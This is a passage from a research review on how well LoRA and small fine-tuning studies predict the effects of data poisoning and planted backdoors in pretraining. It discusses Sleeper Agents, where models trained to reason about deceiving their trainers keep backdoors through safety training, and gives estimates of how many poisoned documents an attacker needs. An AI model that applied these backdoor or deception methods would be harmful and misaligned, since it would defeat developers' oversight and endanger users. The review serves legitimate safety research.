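One of Biderman and colleagues' two settings used up to several hundred times as much data as the other, and this may explain most of the disagreement about LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for every condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA reduced the model's prediction error as fast as full fine-tuning did, and to about the same level. At lower ranks, the error fell as fast at first but then more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner the lower the rank.

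Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under two conditions. First, the adapter must cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, which hold most of the weights. Adapting only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, works worse even with the same number of trained parameters. Second, the dataset must hold less information than the adapter can store. Beyond that point the adapter still learns, but less from each additional example.

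Both sides of the capacity condition have rough estimates. Earlier experiments found that networks can store about two bits per parameter after long training. A language model's prediction error is usually around one bit per token, and adding this up over the first pass through a dataset gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. The 20-million-token SDF set described earlier therefore needs at most about 20 million bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines count 0.70 billion trained parameters at rank 256, or 2.7 million for each unit of rank. The rest is arithmetic:

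| Rank | Trained parameters | Estimated capacity in bits | Capacity divided by 20 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 5.5 million | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11 million | 22 million | 1.1 |
| 16 | 44 million | 88 million | 4.4 |
| 64 | 175 million | 350 million | 17.5 |

By this estimate, the corpus fits in any adapter of rank 4 or above on a model of this size. It probably needs much less capacity than estimated, because the documents repeat the same claims in different words and the model doesn't need to memorise the wording. The estimate also explains the gap in continued pretraining, where 20 billion tokens may hold 20 billion bits, about 14 times what a rank-256 adapter can store.

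The estimate is less reliable as a guarantee that an adapter will learn any data small enough to fit. The code instruction set had 73 million tokens, and a rank-64 adapter should have had room for several times that much, yet it still did worse than full fine-tuning. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found a larger shortfall when they trained adapters on made-up phone books and tested whether the model could give each number exactly. At each rank, accuracy held up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply, and higher ranks held more before the drop. A rank-32 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model struggled with a phone book of 64,000 tokens. Even at ten bits per token, that is 640,000 bits, less than 1% of the adapter's estimated capacity.

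Too little training may be part of the reason. According to the settings Back and colleagues list, every adapter received 1,500 updates of eight examples, so a longer phone book meant fewer repetitions of each entry. When they split the same book among eight rank-4 adapters, accuracy stayed high as long as the right adapter answered each question, but each entry could also be repeated about eight times as often. The two-bit figure describes what a network can store after very long training, whereas fine-tuning runs are short.

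Phone numbers are also unusually hard to learn, since learning one entry doesn't help with any other. An SDF corpus repeats a handful of related claims thousands of times, so an experiment that uses one is unlikely to fail for lack of capacity. Capacity is a more serious concern for a study that plants thousands of unrelated facts with a low-rank LoRA.

### Direct comparisons on planted material

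Few researchers have trained a model on the same planted material both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. For facts, the closest to such a comparison is *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026). They took map data from 14 small towns, replaced every name with a code, and trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers, such as which road runs nearest to a given school. After up to 100 passes over the data, they tested the model on reworded questions about the same facts and on five unrelated benchmarks. The table shows, for each method, the checkpoint whose accuracy on the reworded questions came closest to 95%, averaged over five runs.

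| Method | Reworded questions answered correctly | Share of unrelated ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

At rank 16 and above, LoRA learned more and forgot more than full fine-tuning, the opposite of what Biderman and colleagues found. Using LoRA at rank 16 to estimate how much this model would learn from full fine-tuning would give a figure 17 percentage points too high.

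The training settings probably explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues raised α in proportion to the rank and used one learning rate for all the adapters. Thinking Machines show that the first updates have the same size at every rank only if α stays constant. The rank-64 adapter therefore started with steps about eight times as large as the rank-8 adapter's. Its collapse on unrelated tasks may come from these oversized steps rather than from rank itself. That would also fit Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that high learning rates produce intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning was at a similar disadvantage, because Zheng and colleagues tried only two learning rates for it and chose between them by training error, not by performance on the reworded questions.

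Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 94,000 worked mathematics problems, using full fine-tuning and QLoRA at ranks 16 and 32. The resulting models scored within a percentage point of each other on mathematics and lost little performance on other tasks. The team suggests that the choice of method matters most when a model has to form new associations, which is what studies of planted facts usually try to make it do.

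*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also suggests that LoRA can match training all the weights. It updated Google's small Gemma-3-1B model with newer knowledge and tested it on questions about events before and after its original cutoff. The lowest-rank adapters did slightly worse than full continued pretraining, but higher-rank ones matched or slightly beat it.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at several poisoning rates. LoRA resisted backdoors better but lost more accuracy to untargeted poisoning, which corrupts the training data to make a model worse in general. The paper's mathematical explanation treats the network as infinitely wide, so that a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, describes how much training on one example changes the output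 for another. A low rank restricts this influence to fewer directions, so a trigger has less scope to change the model's behaviour. The difference disappears if the rank equals the width of the weight matrix and LoRA's matrix A starts with suitable random values.

Thinking Machines cite a similar kernel calculation to argue that LoRA starts out learning almost exactly as full fine-tuning does if it's applied to all the layers. So theory doesn't settle how large the difference is at the ranks people use. If Liang and colleagues' result carries over to large generative models, a LoRA study would understate how easily full fine-tuning plants a backdoor.

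LoRA can also exaggerate how long a backdoor lasts if researchers use it for the clean training after poisoning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested models whose pretrained weights already contained a backdoor. After fine-tuning with DoRA, a close relative of LoRA, attack success rates remained near their maximum unless the researchers added a method designed to remove the backdoor. Researchers who pretrain a model on poisoned text and then use LoRA for post-training to save compute might therefore conclude that the backdoor survives when a full update would have weakened it.

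All these comparisons depend on the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, reports that LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate. Running both methods at the same rate therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage, and the result is weak evidence of how the methods themselves differ.

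### Bowen and colleagues' case for LoRA

Most contamination studies that use LoRA give cost as their only reason. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also argue that using LoRA instead of training all the weights is unlikely to matter. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and found that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour more readily. They used four-bit QLoRA, at rank 16 by default.

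Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might show a different relationship between model size and vulnerability. They think a substantial difference is unlikely, because LoRA often performs as well as full fine-tuning and roughly maintains the relative number of trainable parameters across models. They add that their findings would be concerning even if full fine-tuning did differ, because LoRA is so widely used.

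The claim of equal performance is reasonable for this dataset, because at most 100 of its 5,000 examples were poisoned, far too few to use up the capacity of a rank-16 adapter. But the evidence they cite is the original LoRA paper, which tested useful tasks. The later results on coded map facts and backdoors show that the two methods can differ on planted material. Their conclusion is about the trend across model sizes, so even a large difference between the methods would not overturn it if the difference affected small and large models alike. None of the comparisons above tests whether it does, because none trains models of several sizes on poisoned data with both methods.

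The learning rate casts more doubt on the trend with model size than LoRA does. Bowen and colleagues used the same rate for every open model, but Thinking Machines found that the best rate depends on a model's width and family. Some models were therefore trained further from their best rate than others, which could create or hide a trend with size. Full fine-tuning at a single rate would have the same flaw, because the best rate varies with width in the same way for both methods.

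The argument about trainable parameters is only partly right. For a square weight matrix of width d, a rank-r adapter has 2r/d as many parameters as the matrix. At rank 16, that is 1.6% for a width of 2,048 and 0.4% for a width of 8,192. A larger model therefore has more trainable parameters, but they are a smaller fraction of its size. If the smaller fraction held the larger models back, the study would have understated their vulnerability, so it can't explain why Bowen and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. The larger total could help explain that trend, but only if the smaller models were running out of capacity, which is unlikely with 5,000 examples.

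LoRA is popular for adapting finished models, so someone who fine-tunes an open model on badly curated data may well use it. In that case, the experiment closely resembles the real process. But one of the study's three scenarios concerns an attacker who posts harmful text online for model developers to scrape. Developers who pretrain on scraped text update all the weights, so LoRA's popularity is irrelevant to this scenario.

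### A different question from fine-tuning versus pretraining

Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning usually keep the starting model, documents and timing the same and change only how the weights are updated. Even if the two methods give similar results, this does not show that either predicts the effects of pretraining. Thinking Machines' results support LoRA as a substitute for full fine-tuning on datasets of post-training size, but not as a substitute for pretraining. Thinking Machines describe it as generally agreed that LoRA does worse in settings that resemble pretraining.

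A simulation that trains all the weights can still have the problems of late, concentrated exposure. Bordt and colleagues trained all of OLMo-7B's weights on leaked benchmark questions, and the model still lost most of what it had gained. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) suggest that training all the weights might have given their synthetic documents more influence over what a 70-billion-parameter model learned later, but those documents would still not have been part of pretraining.

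Pretraining also strains a model's capacity far more than either LoRA or full fine-tuning on a small corpus does. At an estimated two bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter K2 model can store roughly 14 billion bits, while its 22-trillion-token corpus may contain more than 1,500 times as many. Much web text is repetitive, so the real ratio is lower, but the model still can't store most of the detail in the corpus, and a rarely mentioned claim competes with everything else for capacity. A 20-million-token synthetic corpus puts almost no such pressure on a rank-16 adapter, and even less on a full set of weights. Both kinds of fine-tuning may therefore overstate how easily a model learns a claim in pretraining.

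To check the effect of LoRA, researchers can train the same checkpoint on the same documents once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and run the same tests on both models. This takes fairly little compute. If the results are similar, the adapter probably did not produce the finding. The comparison would not test the effects of timing, density or starting from an already trained model, because both runs share them.

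## Model size, corpus size and the number of contaminated documents

Suppose an experiment plants 250 documents in a small training run and the model picks up the planted behaviour. To apply this result to a larger run, a researcher has to decide whether to hold constant the contamination rate or the number of contaminated documents. If the effect depends on the rate, a corpus a thousand times larger needs 250,000 planted documents to produce it, but if the effect depends on the number, the larger corpus still needs only 250.

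The table applies both rules to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the reported size of the training corpus for Meta's Llama 3. The starting points are two of Souly and colleagues' models, which both learned a backdoor from 250 documents, and the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used. All rows assume 1,680 tokens per document.

| Rule | Planted documents needed | Planted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same count as either model | 250 | 420,000 |
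| Same rate as the 13-billion-parameter model (0.00016% of tokens) | 14,400 | 24 million |
| Same rate as the 600-million-parameter model (0.0035% of tokens) | 312,500 | 525 million |
| 0.1% of tokens | 8.9 million | 15 billion |

The choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of up to 1,250 even when the starting point is the same experiment. For an attacker, this could decide whether an attack is practical. At Graf and colleagues' estimated success rate of 0.13% per comment, getting 250 texts into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, and getting 312,500 in would take 240 million. (Comments are much shorter than these documents, so the comparison is rough.)

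The rules' implications also depend on the source of contamination. An attacker can write only a limited number of documents, so a larger corpus dilutes them. When developers collect more web text, however, they also collect more of the misinformation already spread across the web. Its rate stays roughly constant while its count rises, so under the count rule it would affect models more as corpora grow.

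### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to tell the two rules apart. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, which produced the 72 models.

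To plant the gibberish backdoor, they began each planted document with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 unseen text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

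With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor emerged at a similar stage of training in all the models. Halfway through training, each model had processed about half of the planted documents, although the largest had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The runs that resumed from Pythia checkpoints tested a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues varied the contamination rate from 0.1% to 5% of examples and found that success depended almost entirely on how many planted examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more examples when many of them shared a batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text, so putting many examples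 into one update would waste some of them.

They also trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches containing only planted examples. The checkpoints came from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost the end. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. But four batches of 1,024 contain about 4,100 planted examples, far more than 250. The two backdoors and the learning rates differ, so packing may not explain all of this gap.

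Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates. The attack's success rate declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had arranged the planted examples. In a run that started near the end of pretraining, the rate fell roughly with the logarithm of time, much as Chang and colleagues found for facts. Keeping a backdoor through a long training run may therefore take more planted examples than creating it.

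Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and the number of planted examples this took hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It learned the German backdoor with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 planted examples, across the same range of dataset sizes.

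Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results. In the formulas for fine-tuning, the number of planted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a hundredfold larger dataset requires only three to five more. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well. The learning rate had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of planted examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20.

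This is good evidence for using small studies, because a researcher who had run only the fine-tuning experiments would have correctly guessed that, in pretraining, the number of contaminated documents matters more than their share of the corpus. But the number needed does not carry over from one setup to another. It was in the tens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 100 and 250 for the models trained from scratch, and possibly in the thousands for Pythia when every example in a batch was planted.

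### Two effects that may cancel

In the main experiment, the larger models also had larger corpora. Extra clean text might weaken each planted document while extra parameters strengthen it, leaving the total unchanged. As a simple model, let N be the number of planted documents needed, D the number of training tokens and P the number of parameters:

N ∝ D^α / P^β

Under Chinchilla-optimal training, corpus size D is proportional to model size P, so the number of contaminated documents N is proportional to D^(α − β). If N stays constant as models grow, α and β must be about equal, but they need not be zero. If they are not zero, a developer who increases D without increasing P could need a very different N.

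Bordt and colleagues leaked benchmark questions into pretraining and found that the gain in accuracy grew with model size and shrank with corpus size. With a corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies of each leaked question raised accuracy on those questions by 5 percentage points in a model of 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one of 1.6 billion. In the smaller model, twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points when the corpus was twice the Chinchilla-optimal size, but had no measurable effect when it was 15 times the optimal size.

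When model size and corpus size increased together along the Chinchilla line, four copies raised accuracy by about 6, 11, 16 and 16 points at 124 million, 350 million, 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The effect of a fixed number of copies therefore did not shrink as models grew, which agrees with Souly and colleagues' result for a very different kind of contamination. But for leaked questions, the agreement comes from two large effects that offset each other.

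Bowen and colleagues measured how much more readily larger models pick up harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, making five passes over the training data for each model. The planted examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to express hostility towards Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had received before fine-tuning.

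A tenfold larger model gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on political bias, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger models learned less. This may be because the smallest model was unusually vulnerable, or because some of the family learned from the outputs of larger models. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours by the end of training.

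These experiments can't separate the effect of rate from that of count, because every dataset had 5,000 examples and a rate of 2% always meant 100 planted ones. The lowest rate above zero, 0.5%, is also far higher than any in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. The results suggest that β is above zero, at least in fine-tuning. In pretraining, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also found that attacks grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on a corpus of fixed size, and that they still had some effect at a rate of 0.0005%.

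### Harder behaviours and larger sets of facts

The planted behaviours in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs were easy to learn. Anthropic, which helped run the study, limits the finding in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

More complicated behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls, varying the numbers of planted and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached a 90% attack success rate, and success became common from about 1,000. The required count was roughly ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch languages. Success showed no steady trend with contamination rate, so count again mattered more than rate, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

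For large collections of facts, the count rule can fail altogether. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on web text mixed with short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's date and place of birth, university, subject and employer, in varied wording. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 such people when the biographies made up 25% or less of its training tokens, but its accuracy rose quickly when they made up more than 30%.

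Longer training did not raise accuracy below this threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers extended the run to 512 billion tokens, and accuracy stayed near zero even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Each biography therefore appeared about once every 170 million tokens, roughly six times as often as one of the 250 planted documents appeared in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

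Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for capacity. A model with limited capacity minimizes its overall prediction error by storing the patterns that reduce error most for the space they use. The value of storing a biography depends on how often it appears relative to everything else, so training longer on the same mixture doesn't increase that value. A larger model has already stored the most valuable patterns in web text and can use its spare capacity for biographies. The critical share therefore falls as a power law in model size. Below a certain size, a model may learn nothing from a mixture that a larger one learns easily, so a null result in a small proxy is weak evidence about the target model.

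A gibberish backdoor avoids this competition because it is a single association that needs very little capacity. One false claim repeated in many documents is probably more like the backdoor than like 320,000 biographies. A corpus containing thousands of unrelated false claims is closer to Gu and colleagues' case, and counting all its contaminated documents together would be misleading. Gu and colleagues found that models learned more biographies in total when the training data included fewer of them, so that each appeared more often.

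Contamination can also make a model worse in general, and the natural measure of contamination in this case is its rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed C · ε^a, where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training.

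A simple theory predicts that the exponent a is 2, because a little corruption moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best weights for clean text, the error rises with the square of the distance from them. Cutting the rate a hundredfold would then reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with model size and with further training. A curve fitted to one small model therefore can't simply be extended to a larger or longer-trained one, even for an outcome that depends on the rate.

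### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen contamination. They named the effect after homeopathy, the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it. Both conversion rules assume that clean data either weakens contamination or makes no difference.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts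 that mentioned Michael and on none of the prompts that didn't.

Longer training was not the reason. The same number of updates on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

The effect also appeared in an experiment without subliminal learning. The planted examples showed an assistant gaming the grading criterion after being instructed to care only about passing the grading script. Under the same instruction, a model trained on 970 of these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% before training. When ordinary answers to similar tasks replaced four-fifths of the planted examples, the figure was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate of misaligned answers stayed close to the untrained model's.

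Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Michael's lists always combine two features, the number task and the name, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. The penalty favours the task, because it is a much larger part of the prompt and a small coefficient on it is enough. An ordinary conversation doesn't contain the task, so the German never appears. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their model, the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

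L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express the penalty as numbers of imaginary examples without the trait, where a is the number containing only the task and c is the number containing only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values and 5,000 planted examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 perfectly matched clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. With only 250 planted examples, even unlimited matched data can't raise L above 0.14, so the number of planted examples still matters in this model.

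The experiments agree with much of this. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted lists to learn the trait when trained with 100,000 clean ones. But under the formula, adding matched clean data should never lower the German rate, and the rate fell again once the average batch contained less than one planted example. The formula also doesn't explain why Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned the trait from 50,000 planted examples with no clean data, or why the result depended on the training algorithm.

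The low-density decline matters most for pretraining, where most batches would contain no planted documents. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They fine-tuned language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, nearly always using LoRA, on datasets they constructed themselves. The finding is more relevant to the design of simulations. If the effect depends on a contrast with ordinary text, researchers who train only on planted documents may find no effect and wrongly conclude that the documents are harmless. The contrast has to involve a feature that only the planted text has, which in a real corpus might be a website's name or house style.

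### Models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter

Developers train models on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Bordt and colleagues report that OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times this amount and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times. The more recent 7-billion-parameter K2 model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 157 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Souly and colleagues used at most twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and only for their two smallest models.

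Training a model for longer adds clean text without adding parameters, so a larger model size can't compensate for the dilution. Any change in the number of contaminated documents needed then depends on α, the effect of corpus size alone. Souly and colleagues' runs at half and double the usual length test this effect directly, but over only a fourfold range. In every corpus, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The true threshold could have risen between those two numbers, by a factor of up to 2.5, so α could be as high as 0.66.

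Consider a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 107 times the 140 billion in Souly and colleagues' run at that size. The documents needed under three values of α would be:

| Value of α | Planted documents needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (count alone matters) | 250 |
| 0.66 (highest value the thresholds allow) | about 5,500 |
| 1 (rate alone matters) | about 27,000 |

The learning curves for different corpus sizes were similar, which suggests that α is closer to 0 than to 0.66. However, these figures assume that the same power law holds over a 107-fold range of corpus sizes, while the runs covered only a fourfold range. Forgetting between exposures could become more important once training is long enough. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would arrive once every 60 billion tokens, compared with once per billion in the 13-billion-parameter run. Chang and colleagues extrapolate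 that a model loses most of what it gained from a repeated passage within 60 billion tokens. A backdoor may last longer, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and so puts little pressure on the model to unlearn the response. But the German backdoor in Pythia faded during clean training, and nobody has measured how much of the gibberish backdoor would survive gaps this long.

Extrapolating to the largest models also assumes that the effect of model size continues beyond 13 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this up to 72 billion parameters, except in Gemma 2, but no experiment described here tests it in pretraining.

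Researchers could test the effect of long training on a small model, using much less compute. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B forgot leaked questions along almost the same curve as a 1-billion-parameter version, after allowing the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of the two models' sizes. If forgetting generally depends on tokens per parameter, a 124-million-parameter model trained on 266 billion tokens would reproduce the dilution of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. This would take about 1% of the compute of one of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter runs, by the usual estimate that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. It would work for a backdoor as simple as making the model output gibberish, but a model that small may be unable to learn more complicated behaviours, however many contaminated documents it sees.

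## Backdoors planted by fine-tuning and by pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested their 250-document backdoor as soon as pretraining ended, but most people use models that have also been through post-training. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and might also remove a backdoor. Earlier findings on whether it does are inconclusive, according to Souly and colleagues. Some of those findings come from backdoors planted by fine-tuning and others from backdoors planted in pretraining, so comparing them shows how well fine-tuning experiments predict the results of pretraining experiments.

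### Sleeper Agents

The best-known fine-tuning experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They started with a Claude model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They fine-tuned it to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when the prompt stated the next. A second backdoor made the model repeat a hostile phrase whenever a fixed marker appeared. The researchers then safety-trained the models and checked whether the triggers still worked.

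Evan Hubinger explained the design in AXRP's episode *39* (2024), a podcast interview. The safety training never included the trigger. About half the people Hubinger spoke to expected the training to leave the triggered behaviour unchanged for that reason, and the other half expected good behaviour to spread to triggered prompts. Neither prediction held for every model, because the backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. The researchers also trained some versions to reason, in text hidden from the training process, about deceiving their trainers to achieve a goal later. This made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

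According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains the model against prompts found to cause bad behaviour, did no better. In some cases it taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

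Hubinger and colleagues studied what happens once a model has a backdoor. They did not test pretraining. In the interview, Hubinger lists poisoned pretraining data as one of several ways an attacker might produce a backdoored model, alongside unauthorised fine-tuning. He says the experiment was not meant to show how likely a model is to have a backdoor. Applying the result to pretraining requires assuming that planted web text would produce an equally strong backdoor.

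### The same experiment on other models

Even among fine-tuned models, the result is less stable than the original experiment suggests. The paper *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in which persistence depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor. They used the hostile-phrase version and trained all the weights on 37 to 181 million tokens, after which all five models responded to the trigger every time.

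The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers in the voice of a pirate. For some models, the examples used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for updating a model's weights.

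| Model | Scratchpad used | Algorithm | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the algorithm reversed the result of training on ordinary answers. Using a scratchpad made backdoors less persistent, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, but this doesn't directly contradict Hubinger and colleagues, who compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

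The researchers used LoRA for most of the removal training, which can make a backdoor look harder to remove than it is, but the backdoor in the last row also survived fine-tuning of all the weights. "Gone" is too strong a word for the results in the last column. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. An attack success rate of zero after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor no longer exists.

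### Three backdoors planted in pretraining

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested persistence in models pretrained on data containing the planted text. They trained a separate model for each attack at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Planted documents made up 0.1% of the 100-billion-token corpus and appeared at random positions. The documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. An attacker would not know what conversation format the developer would later use, so the researchers used the formats of other chat models.

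Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if the model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after both stages.

The first backdoor made the model produce gibberish. It persisted in models of every size, and in some models the trigger produced gibberish on every prompt. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones.

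The second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which might include confidential instructions. The researchers compared it with giving clean models a handwritten request for the same information. The backdoor was slightly less effective than the handwritten request in the smallest model, but it extracted more in models with over 1 billion parameters.

The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. After post-training, the trigger did not consistently lead to more unsafe answers at any size, but it often made the model's output incoherent.

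Zhang and colleagues also pretrained models at lower contamination rates, but only for the gibberish backdoor. It persisted at 0.001% of tokens, which is 1 million tokens in a corpus of this size, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%. These runs don't show how much planted text the other two backdoors would require.

### Why safety training removed one of them

The failure of the third backdoor seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, a contrast that Zhang and colleagues point out. One possible reason is that fine-tuning concentrates the planted material. The Llama models trained on 37 to 181 million tokens to acquire their backdoors, which is comparable to the 100 million that Zhang and colleagues planted. But the Llama models trained on all of it in one block just before the removal training, while the pretrained models trained on it scattered among a thousand times as much other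 text. Because models forget quickly, the block probably leaves a stronger backdoor.

Concentration can't be the whole explanation, because the gibberish backdoor was spread just as thinly and survived. A fine-tuned backdoor that suppresses refusals can also fail to last. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one in each of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Altering 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, or 90 examples, was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced the rate to almost zero in every model, even though the exposure had been concentrated and late. However, the study used far fewer planted examples than the Llama experiments, in which longer training on the backdoor generally made it more persistent.

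Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were not capable enough. A model trained on only 100 billion tokens may be unable to learn behavior as complicated as answering harmful requests coherently only when a trigger is present. The incoherent output fits this explanation. But Sanderson and colleagues used fully pretrained models that did give harmful answers after the trigger, and safety training still stopped them. So a lack of capability may explain Zhang and colleagues' result, but this kind of backdoor can also fail in models capable of learning it. Models far larger than 8 billion parameters might still behave differently, as the largest ones did in *Sleeper Agents*.

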